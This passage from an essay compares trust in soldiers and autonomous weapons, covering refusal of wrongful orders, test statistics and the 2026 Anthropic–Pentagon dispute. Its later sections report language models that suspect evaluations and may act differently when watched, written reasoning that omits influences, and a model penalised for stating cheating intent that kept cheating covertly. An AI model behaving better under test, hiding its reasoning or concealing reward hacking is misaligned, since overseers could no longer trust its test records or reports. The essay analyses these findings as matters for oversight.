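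The invented figure of 0.3 is near the bottom of that range. But refusing on a questionnaire is easier than refusing in front of an officer, and Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the poll, calls whether troops would disobey "a murkier question" (UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*). Heller thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians die in massacres. This inference is weak because the count leaves out massacres that soldiers refused to commit.

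The calculation also treats every wrongful killing as equal. If a wrongful order typically kills twenty people and a soldier's own crime kills one, each refusal saves twenty lives instead of one, and the break-even point falls from 3.2 per cent to about 0.17 per cent, or roughly one order in 600. Research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, reported in Air Force Times, also found that when some troops disobey illegal orders, others find it easier to do the same. However, crimes can spread through a unit too, and a soldier acting alone can kill far more than one person.

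A machine does not have to obey every order either. Arkin proposes storing the basic laws of war in a weapon's long-term memory so that it would refuse to attack anyone it identified as a civilian. Changing those laws would require two keys. If such a weapon refused 20 per cent of wrongful orders and soldiers refused 30 per cent, the soldiers' advantage would be only 10 percentage points, and the break-even point would rise to about 9 per cent. If the weapon refused at least as many wrongful orders as soldiers did and added no errors, soldiers would have no advantage at any value of *w*.

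### Trusting those who give the orders

If *r* and *a* are fixed, the choice depends on *w*, and therefore on how much one trusts the people who give the orders. Someone who thinks an army's orders are almost always rightful has little need for soldiers who might refuse them and good reason to worry about soldiers committing crimes of their own, but someone who expects many wrongful orders should want soldiers to be able to refuse. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warns that emotionless robots could serve as tools of repressive dictators. A dictator's subjects might sensibly prefer ordinary conscripts to more accurate machines, even if some of the conscripts were brutal.

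This makes commanders poor judges of the question. A commander usually believes that her own orders are rightful, so she will set *w* close to zero and conclude that an obedient machine is safer. The farmer by the road may set it much higher. Even if they agreed about every test result and every crime that soldiers have committed, they could still disagree about whether a soldier or a machine should guard the road.

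Wrongful orders and refusals are also unlikely to be independent. A government that plans a massacre can choose troops who hate the victims and punish anyone who hesitates, so *r* may be lowest where *w* is highest. Even so, it has to find those troops and keep them loyal, and with obedient machines it would need far fewer willing people. If the same government held both of Arkin's keys, a machine's built-in refusals would be no protection, because the government could switch off the refusals when it gave the order. It could give one key to a court or a foreign ally that it doesn't control, but it would then have to accept that someone else could stop its weapons, much as Thompson stopped the troops at My Lai.

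## Reliability as a ground for trusting a machine

A machine that obeys every rightful order can still mistake a farmer for a mine-layer. The comparison of refusals and atrocities left out such errors, but every real weapon makes some. Armies test a weapon to find out how often it errs, and a good test record is the most obvious ground for process-based trust. How much trust the record justifies depends on the number of trials, how closely they resemble the war, and whether the machine behaves the same way in the war as it did in the trials.

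### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers fly the loitering munition over a mock road 300 times. Each time an actor playing a farmer digs at the roadside, and the munition never attacks him. This doesn't show that it never would. If it attacks farmers with probability *p* on each flight, independently of the other flights, its chance of getting through *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

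(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When a munition completes a large number of test flights, *n*, without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is very close to 3/*n*. After 300 such flights, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under 1 per cent, because a munition with a higher rate would have completed all 300 without a failure less than one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is under 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 flights without a failure.

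The remaining 5 per cent matters when an army has many designs to choose from. If it tests twenty, each of which would attack one farmer in a hundred, on average one will complete 300 flights without a failure, and the army is likely to buy that one. A single failure in 300 flights raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then correct the fault, the program is a new version, and strictly the count starts again.

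A flight is also evidence about a particular mistake only if the munition has a chance to make it. If the munition meets a farmer on thirty of the 300 flights and never attacks one, the upper bound on its chance of attacking a farmer it meets is about 10 per cent. The crew whose munition made no mistakes in forty trials over empty desert learned nothing about whether it would attack farmers. And if the same three actors appear in the same clothes every time, 300 flights may provide little more information than a handful.

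### Engagements unlike the tests

In a war, some engagements won't resemble the trials. Perhaps there is snow on the ground, or the farmers have started working by torchlight. Suppose that 5 per cent of engagements are unfamiliar in some such way, and that in the worst case the munition fails in all of them. After 300 clean flights, the bound on its overall failure rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%,

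or about 6 per cent. More trials of the same kind hardly improve it.

| Clean trials | Bound if the war resembles the trials | Bound if 5% of engagements are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The munition may work well in snow, but anyone who expects it to is relying on something besides the test record, such as an understanding of how the classifier works.

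The 5 per cent figure is invented and would be hard to replace with a measured one, because testers who could list all the unfamiliar situations would have tested them. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies of autonomous weapons and related systems and reports that nobody can fully assure such a weapon's reliability in the field, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and it will meet situations that nobody expected. The enemy will try to create some of those situations. Soldiers meet unfamiliar situations too, but a soldier who has never seen a farmer working by torchlight still knows what a farmer is.

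Commanders can lower the upper bound on the failure rate by not using the munition in places unlike the test range. If only 1 per cent of engagements are unfamiliar, 300 failure-free trials give a bound of about 2 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent from 3,000 such trials without the restriction.

### A weapon, its user and a setting

The importance of restrictions supports the central claim of Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that reliability is a property of a weapon, its user and a setting together. Even a rifle has no single reliability score. It may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. It also jams less for a marine who regularly clears sand from the breech than for someone who doesn't know to. An autonomous weapon depends on more people than a rifle does. Wood thinks a robot rifleman would need at least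 a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working, and a laboratory test can't show how well they will do their jobs.

Wood also distinguishes reliability from doing what one would wish. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view, and most cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires such a missile where the strongest source is civilian, it will "predictably misbehave", and Wood blames the person who fired it. *Bombs, Bots and the Principle of Distinction* makes a similar point about anti-tank weapons that find vehicles by their sound or vibrations. Such a weapon might attack a tractor, so a commander has to consider whether there are any in the area.

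Both examples involve limits that can be stated in one sentence. A commander who knows that a missile seeks the strongest radio source can work out where not to use it. Nobody can describe as simply what the classifier over the road responds to, which is one reason Roff and Danks thought soldiers would struggle to predict such weapons. An opaque system can still be highly reliable, as Wood's combat dogs are, but its operator knows it is reliable only in the kinds of setting where people have already tried it. A good user of an opaque weapon may therefore be mainly one who refuses to launch it in other kinds of setting.

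### A thousand identical machines

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose a thousand soldiers at separate outposts each have to decide whether to shoot a man by a road, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly shooting him, independently of the others. On average they will wrongly shoot ten men, and the number will nearly always be between four and sixteen.

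A thousand identical munitions over the same roads could also each have a 1 per cent chance of error, but with all their errors falling on the one night in a hundred when something makes their shared program fail. For example, an aid agency might have given every village the same grey irrigation pipes, which the program classifies as mines. The munitions would make a thousand errors that night and none on the other ninety-nine, which still averages ten errors a night.

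Testers could easily miss a flaw like this. If they fly 300 trials over three nights, they have a 97 per cent chance of missing the night that triggers it, and they can't rely on the rule of 3/*n* because the trials aren't independent. A second munition running the same program would be a poor check on the first for the same reason.

The contrast between munitions and soldiers is less stark in practice. Munitions flying over different roads receive different images, so few flaws would affect all of them at once. Soldiers' errors aren't independent either, since a rumour or a comrade's death can enrage a whole company, as happened before My Lai. Still, a thousand soldiers in different places have different histories, and it is hard to imagine that the same pipe would fool them all.

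Ten wrongful deaths every night and a thousand on one night in a hundred have the same average, but a thousand in one night could widen a war, and nobody would have time to learn from the first of them. An army could reduce this danger by launching ten munitions, finding out what they hit, and only then launching more. One wrongful attack would be a warning about every other munition, whereas one soldier's mistake reveals much less about her comrades. However, this precaution is slow, and it works only if somebody goes to the site to see who was killed.

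### The road that looked safe

Some American units in Iraq used software to choose the safest routes for their convoys, based on records of attacks and other incidents. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes a case in which the software recommended a road where a convoy was then attacked and American soldiers died. The road had been one of the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it. With no convoys there, there were no recent attacks to record, and the software came to rate the road as one of the safer ones.

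Three hundred trips without an attack would have been good evidence that the road was safe. If there have been no trips, the lack of attacks is not evidence either way, and 3/*n* is undefined because *n* is zero. The software evidently gave too little weight to how many convoys had taken the road.

Evans, in *Blind Brains and Moral Machines*, distinguishes bad decisions caused by poor judgement about the available information from those caused by poor information. Evans thinks autonomous weapons could in principle judge the information they have better than people do. Whether they could also have better information is an open question that depends on how engineers design them.

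The convoy software's choice of road may reflect poor judgement as well as poor information, because it takes judgement to notice that one's information is inadequate. Anyone who saw only a list of recent attacks might have chosen the same road, but a thoughtful officer might have wondered why a road through a violent area had no attacks on it, and asked someone who had been there longer. People often fail to notice such gaps, and we sometimes blame them for it, as when a commander orders a strike without checking who is in the building. Evans argues that we should hold autonomous weapons to the same standard. Bad data would then excuse a weapon no more than it excuses a negligent officer, although those who built and launched the weapon should answer for it.

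If armies test a machine only on a prepared set of pictures, they learn how well it judges those pictures but not what it does when the decisive fact is missing from them, for example that the army closed the road yesterday and an attack would gain almost nothing. To find that out, they would have to include trials in which the right response is to look for more information or not to attack.

Pfaff tells the story to ask when an operator can reasonably trust such a system. He answers in part that operators and commanders must know enough about how it works to see how it will interpret instructions. An operator who knew how little significance the software gave to unused roads might have rejected its advice. Pfaff adds that where operators can't intervene, armies should use a system only if they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

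### How reliable is reliable enough?

Simpson and Müller set a stricter standard than Pfaff's, starting from civil engineering. No bridge can withstand everything, so somebody has to decide what loads, floods and earthquakes it must survive, given the cost of making it stronger and the danger if it falls. They call this required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For some products, a single failure doesn't show that the product falls below that level. If regulators accept that one patient in a thousand will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets the standard. Likewise, one dead farmer would not prove that a weapon fell below its tolerance level, because someone would also have to know how many other farmers it had spared.

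Simpson and Müller think morality requires lethal robots to expose civilians on the other side to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as is technically feasible. Protecting one's own troops doesn't count towards meeting these requirements, so a munition that saves fifty soldiers but raises the share of farmers it wrongly kills from 1 to 2 per cent does not meet them. Regulators have a duty to set the permitted level of risk and inspect the weapons, engineers to build weapons that meet it, and commanders to use them only in the conditions it assumes. If they all do their duty and a malfunction still kills a farmer, his death may be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame.

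Simpson and Müller compare the farmer to people in a valley that often floods. A dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. The comparison works if soldiers would have come to the farmer's road anyway. If the army came only because robots made it easier to go to war, he was safer without them. Simpson and Müller treat the worry that such weapons make war too likely as a separate objection, but more frequent war also raises the farmer's risk. If robots make half as many errors per mission and the army flies three times as many missions, his risk goes up by half.

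Simpson and Müller also care about how risk is distributed. They describe a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about twenty people die. Another leads to only eleven deaths, but a million people face five times their original risk. They object to the second policy, even though it saves more lives, because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. A flaw shared by every munition could distribute risk in the same way. The munitions might be safer than soldiers for most farmers but far more dangerous for those who own grey pipes. Simpson and Müller apply their conditions to civilians as a whole, but their reasoning seems to require that the weapon be safer for each group. Trials with one group, even 300 of them, may be weak evidence of safety for another.

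Simpson and Müller's standard concerns the actual risk, but a regulator has only evidence of it. If soldiers wrongly shoot 1 per cent of the farmers they have to judge, slightly more than 300 trials without an error would show that the munition does better, provided the war resembled the trials. If 5 per cent of engagements could be unlike the trials, no number of trials would show this. Nobody has a good figure for the soldiers either, since surveys of misconduct don't measure how often soldiers kill the wrong person. Simpson and Müller want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing. They expect weapons to meet the standard most easily in the air, under water and in other places where civilians rarely go, but testing alone may never be enough to justify a licence for use on a road lined with farms.

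### Machines that suspect a test

These calculations assume that a machine behaves in trials as it would in a war under the same conditions. That assumption is safe for the munition's classifier, because the same picture always produces the same score. But people behave differently when they know they are taking part in an experiment, a "laboratory effect" described in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021). In controlled experiments, some AI systems for reading medical scans made doctors better at finding cancers. In clinics, the same systems raised costs without improving detection. One explanation is that the doctors in the experiments knew researchers were watching.

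Advanced language models can suspect a test too. Some versions of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, have said during evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, has also found that a model often considered this possibility. These findings don't show that suspicion makes a model behave better. But if a model does behave differently when it suspects a test, 300 clean trials put a bound only on its failure rate while it suspects one. Nearly all engagements in a war could then differ from the tests.

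A model could also mistake a real situation for a test. Suppose an agent's instructions describe a simulated exercise, but someone has accidentally connected it to an armed aircraft over a real village. If the agent discounts the signs that the village is real, it may attack people it would otherwise have spared.

Soldiers know when they are on exercise, and some behave worse on real patrols. Their commanders can allow for this because they have a fair idea of what frightened or angry people do when nobody is watching. Nobody has comparable experience of language-model agents in combat. Testers can make trials more realistic, or observe an agent on real missions before anyone arms it. But an agent that understands its surroundings well enough to weigh what the soldier at the outpost weighed may also be able to recognise a test. Test records are therefore most informative about simple machines,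 which are the least able to make the judgements that proportionality requires.

### Trusting the people behind the tests

Few of the people who depend on a weapon can read its test results, let alone repeat the tests. A commander has to trust the testers to have chosen realistic trials, counted the failures honestly and tested the version she has. A tester whose employer will lose a contract if the weapon fails has a reason to choose easy trials. So process-based trust in a machine usually depends on trust in people, including their values and motives.

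For a related reason, Tate denies that engineers can build trust into a system. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in particular contexts. Different people, Tate points out, need different evidence. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it announced that the first flight had carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Regulators could learn nothing about the aircraft from the passenger list, but members of the public, who couldn't assess the redesign, could at least judge whether a captain would put his family on a plane he thought unsafe.

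The farmer by the road has no such reassurance, since the munition's makers don't send their mothers to dig beside it. Simpson and Müller's inspectors could help if they were independent of both the maker and the army, but the farmer would also have to believe that they were. In most wars they would work for the government attacking his country.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who should control a military AI and whether it was reliable enough for lethal use. The Pentagon had included the company in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025, according to the court opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's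 head, demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 he formally excluded it from the department's supply chain as a security risk.

Anthropic based its refusal on autonomous weapons partly on reliability. Anthropic said in a statement that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. It had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, it said, and the department had not accepted. A company that says this about its own product is more believable than one that says the opposite, because it is turning down a use it could have sold. (A reputation for caution can also be good for business.)

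The Pentagon's doubts were about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told DefenseScoop that the department would not let AI suppliers set the rules for using AI. He said that the "policy preference" built into Claude could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. At the time, American forces were still using Claude in the war on Iran, even though their own department had declared its maker a risk.

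Anthropic and the Pentagon were counting different failures. Anthropic's statement was about a model making mistakes that endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon was at least as concerned about a model refusing a lawful task in the middle of an operation. If a model declines to attack the man by the road because he may be a farmer, and the commander thinks the attack lawful, her testers would record a failure. If the man is a farmer, he would consider the refusal a success. A failure rate therefore means little without a definition of failure, and the people who write the test usually work for the army or the maker.

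On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic encodes into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber".

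The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law's definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This resembles process-based trust, applied to a company. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Whichever side is right about the statute, openness matters to trust because a commander can plan around a restriction that the maker has announced, as she can around the known behavior of an anti-radiation missile, but not around sabotage that is hidden from her. But when a company trains values into a model instead of writing a list of forbidden tasks, even the company may be unable to predict exactly when the model will refuse.

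The ruling didn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and the legal dispute continues. In August a judge in California had blocked a parallel designation under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. On November 20 Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

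Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A presidential memo in June also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This should help ensure that the version in the field is the one that was tested. But the supplier still trained that version before delivering it, and officials will often need the supplier to tell them what a proposed modification does. The memo also lets the government block the correction of a fault that the supplier has found, so the people on the ground have to trust the government to allow it.

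## Whether stated reasons match the causes of a decision

A commander can use a soldier's stated reasons as a guide in situations that no test covered, but only if those reasons are the ones that moved her to act. Davidson's soldier, who might have shot a mine-layer either to protect a convoy or out of revenge, would presumably tell his commander that he did it to protect the convoy. If he actually did it out of revenge, he could be lying, or he could sincerely believe what he says. Psychologists have studied such sincere mistakes since the 1970s, and AI researchers have more recently found something similar in language models.

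### Stockings and swapped faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. The paper also describes a similar study in which 378 people compared nightgowns.

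They also had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, aiming to prompt the answer "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide. People also named influences that had no detectable effect, such as the noise of a power saw running outside while they watched a film. More than half of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film.

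Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson review, showed that people become less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders rises, and that they persistently deny that the others influenced them. So a soldier who watches a comrade beat a prisoner may sincerely say he did not step in because he thought the prisoner was resisting, when the main reason was the presence of six other soldiers.

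Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the process behind their decisions. They apply ordinary theories about what usually causes such a decision, and so are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The studies can't show how often people are wrong in general, since the two psychologists picked situations in which they expected mistakes. (They admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

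The stocking choices may not show that people were mistaken about their reasons. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people usually look at a row of stockings from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last, they will choose the pair on the far right and be correct to say that they were judging quality. Position affected only the order in which they looked. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with what triggered it.

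That reply doesn't work as well for choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

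The explanations for the wrong face were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. Others must have been about the original choice, so they could include part of the real reason. For example, one person holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile.

Later studies suggest that the original figures understate how often people detect changes to their choices. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5 per cent of the changes. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which concerned eyewitnesses, participants detected 19 per cent immediately and 61 per cent at some point.

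Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran the experiment on a computer, gave participants five seconds to look at each swapped picture, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first version, 41 people chose between colour photographs and objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Once they knew about the trick, they correctly picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at both reported and unreported swaps.

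In a second version with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Their pupils had again widened, but pupils can react to something a person isn't aware of. So choice blindness may still be real for faces, which are also harder to remember.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than the earlier work implied. But people's accounts of those choices may still be unreliable. Ten of the 41 people in the first version never objected to a swap, mostly because they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of those ten said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. If an officer tells a soldier that she must have seen the man put something in the hole, she too may notice the error and go along with it.

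### What people can report about themselves

Other research shows that people can describe some of their decisions quite accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants each made a hundred choices between homes to rent or films to watch, which differed in nine respects, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given to each respect, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, calculated from the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

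Participants might have achieved this accuracy by watching their own choices, as an outsider could. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to infer the weights. The observers did clearly worse, so the participants seem to have known something about their decisions that the observers could not see. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the weights into a choice, and only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified their whole method.

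These findings can be reconciled with Nisbett and Wilson's. The participants had all nine considerations in front of them and knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They were reporting on things they had deliberately weighed, whereas the shoppers and bystanders were denying influences they had never thought of as reasons. If the soldier at the outpost says that the bicycle mattered more to her than the time of day, her commander has fair grounds to believe her. He has much weaker grounds, however honest she is, if she says that her friend's death last week made no difference. Even her report about the bicycle may be less reliable than one about renting a home, because she decided in seconds and was frightened.

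### Thinking that one understands a human

People also overestimate how well they understand one another's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked about 400 people how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Participants who first had to explain the process in detail were less confident, especially about the judge, and their averages were 3.22 and 3.03. Experiments about recruiters and radiologists showed the same pattern, though people who had tried to explain the recruiter's process still felt they understood it noticeably better than the algorithm's.

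Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume that another human does the same. Some participants first read that ordinary people find it very difficult to predict reoffending, while others read that it was easy. Explaining the judge's process then lowered ratings by about 0.5 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second. What participants had read made no reliable difference to the result for the algorithm. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, likewise found that people overrate their understanding of how human doctors decide.

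That casts doubt on some of the trust based on reasons in the missile strike experiments, where people seemed to excuse a drone pilot for reasons they had imagined. Bonezzi's ratings measure only how well people feel they understand a decision, but a commander who trusts a soldier because he "knows how she thinks" may be relying on the same feeling. In another experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues found that the illusion increased trust in human decisions.

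### Explaining a machine

To explain why the classifier over the road gave the farmer a score of 0.87, engineers can run a second program that makes small changes to the picture, records how the score changes, and fits a much simpler model that approximates the classifier's scores for similar pictures. The simpler model might give the most weight to the long object and the crouching posture. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a widely used program of this kind, LIME, which can report that a classifier identified an object as an acoustic guitar because of its bridge and fretboard.

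Such an explanation is after the fact, because the classifier never used the simpler model to reach its score. It may reliably predict what the classifier would do with a slightly different picture, but not with a very different one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, notes that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, so nobody would need both. She prefers to use models simple enough for people to follow from the start.

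An account of the process itself would have to describe the steps that produced the score. Engineers can print out every multiplication, but nobody could understand millions of them as a reason. A more useful method is to change something inside the system and check whether the output changes as predicted, as researchers did with the model trained on Othello moves. This can show that a particular internal state contributed to a decision, but it usually can't rule out other contributing causes.

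Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer depends on the written steps, those steps are part of what caused it. But the model may also be influenced by something it never writes down. If someone asks for its reasons after it has answered, it generates a new explanation from the preceding text, which may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested how much models' written reasoning leaves out by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint less than half the time. Later that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that were too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. The reasoning nearly always showed when a model had used one of these hints. OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for writing about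 its intention to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it.

Somewhat as in people, a model's written reasoning seems most informative about considerations the model had to work through, and least informative about influences that required no reasoning. So if an agent reports that it held its fire because of a bicycle, a commander can't assume that the bicycle was decisive. But she can have engineers delete the bicycle from the scene and see whether the agent still holds its fire.

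A wrong explanation may also do harm. Wood argues that explanations help only people who already trust the system and its explanations. Wood also argues that a weapon that gives no explanations may deserve more trust than one that gives misleading ones. Without explanations, an operator at least knows that she has to judge for herself.

### A double standard?

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who demand full transparency from machines are applying a double standard. As Peters reports their argument, human decisions also depend on hunches and impressions, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Nobody demands a complete causal account of a judge's brain before accepting a sentence. They conclude that machines should only have to explain their decisions as people do to one another, by giving reasons. The philosopher Cameron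 Buckner makes a similar case and cites choice blindness as evidence.

Zerilli has also suggested that explanations should let people predict what a system will do significantly better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. This is a sensible test, and armies could run it by having officers read the reasons that soldiers and machines gave for twenty decisions and then try to predict the next twenty.

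Bonezzi and colleagues' results support part of the charge, because people's greater comfort with human deciders rests partly on an illusion. But the evidence that human explanations are generally worthless is weaker than it looked when Zerilli and Buckner wrote. Peters also objects that they go from claiming that people are often mistaken about their reasons to the much stronger claim that human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. Even if soldiers and machines were equally opaque, one might conclude that armies should ask more of soldiers. A fault in a program shared by a thousand munitions would also justify a more thorough inquiry than one soldier's lapse.

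Peters's main reply is that giving a reason can commit a person to acting on it, as well as describe what happened in their head. When the soldier tells her comrades that she doesn't shoot at men with bicycles until she has seen what they are doing, they will expect her to behave that way and she will feel inconsistent if she doesn't, so she tends to make what she said true. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the classifier, which will score the next picture the same way regardless of the explanation. Peters claims only that such commitments sometimes make human decisions more transparent and trustworthy, and allows that machines could still be better overall.

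On this view, a reason can misstate why someone acted and still be useful. The soldier may have held her fire because she was distracted, and thought of the bicycle only when somebody asked. If she takes her explanation seriously, she will look for bicycles from then on. Grassi and colleagues mention reports of something similar in choice-blindness experiments, in which people's preferences shifted after they received the option they had rejected.

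The same mechanism can also lead someone to repeat a bad decision. A soldier who has told an inquiry that anyone digging at dusk is a threat may feel bound to treat the next farmer he sees digging at dusk as a threat.

According to Peters, Jocelyn Maclure, another critic of Zerilli's argument, thinks that legal norms and social checks can make up for individuals' poor insight into themselves. A court can question a soldier about her reasons, compare her answers with other witnesses' testimony, and punish her if she lied. These checks work much better against lies than against sincere mistakes, since the threat of prison can't help her notice an influence she was never aware of. The threat also gives her a motive to describe an unlawful shot in lawful terms. And a court can question a machine's makers and commission experiments on the machine, so institutions may improve our knowledge of both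 soldiers and machines.

Language-model agents, which Peters didn't consider, have something like a commitment. An agent's earlier notes in a task become part of the text it works from, so if it has written that it will wait when it sees a bicycle, it may well wait. But whether or not such agents act for reasons, the note affects a later mission only if the people who run the agent save it and supply it again, and anyone with access can delete it without the agent objecting.

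### One mistaken strike, investigated twice

A farmer is killed at dusk while clearing a drain with a long-handled rake. Half a minute earlier, someone at the next outpost said over the radio, "They're out again tonight," referring to another road. An investigator, Major Hale, has to find out why the farmer was killed.

Suppose first that the soldier shot him. She tells Hale that he was crouching over a hole, holding something long, and that he ducked when he saw the outpost. Hale can check some of this. The drain and the rake were there, and another soldier also saw him duck. The soldier who fired says the ducking convinced her, and this is probably some evidence that it did, because she remembers weighing it.

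Hale then plays her the radio recording and asks whether the remark influenced her. She says she barely heard it. She may be right, but the shopper who chose the right-hand stockings was equally sure. The timing makes Hale suspicious, but he can't test his suspicion because he can't rerun her decision a hundred times with the radio off. If he presses her, she may start to agree with him because he is a major and seems to know the answer.

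He learns more by asking what she would do next time. She says in front of her lieutenant that she will not fire until she sees someone put an object in the ground, and that she will ask the next outpost which road they mean. The lieutenant writes this down. If she shoots another farmer without asking, he can hold her to what she said, take her off the post or have her prosecuted.

Now suppose an armed aircraft with a language-model agent on board killed the farmer and flew home. Hale has the camera images, the orders, a transcript of the radio traffic, the program's version number and the agent's written reasoning. The reasoning mentions the hole, the long object and the ducking, but not the radio. So far he knows about as much as he did from the soldier. He could ask the agent why it attacked, but it would compose an explanation from the same log he has already read.

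He can, however, run the decision again. His engineers give the same version of the agent the same inputs 200 times. Its outputs vary, and it attacks in 150 of the runs. When they delete only the radio remark and run it another 200 times, it attacks in 30. The remark raised the chance of an attack from 15 to 75 per cent. If it never prevented an attack that would otherwise have happened, about 120 of the 150 attacks, or four in five, depended on it. Hale therefore has good evidence that the remark probably led to the farmer's death, although neither decider mentioned it.

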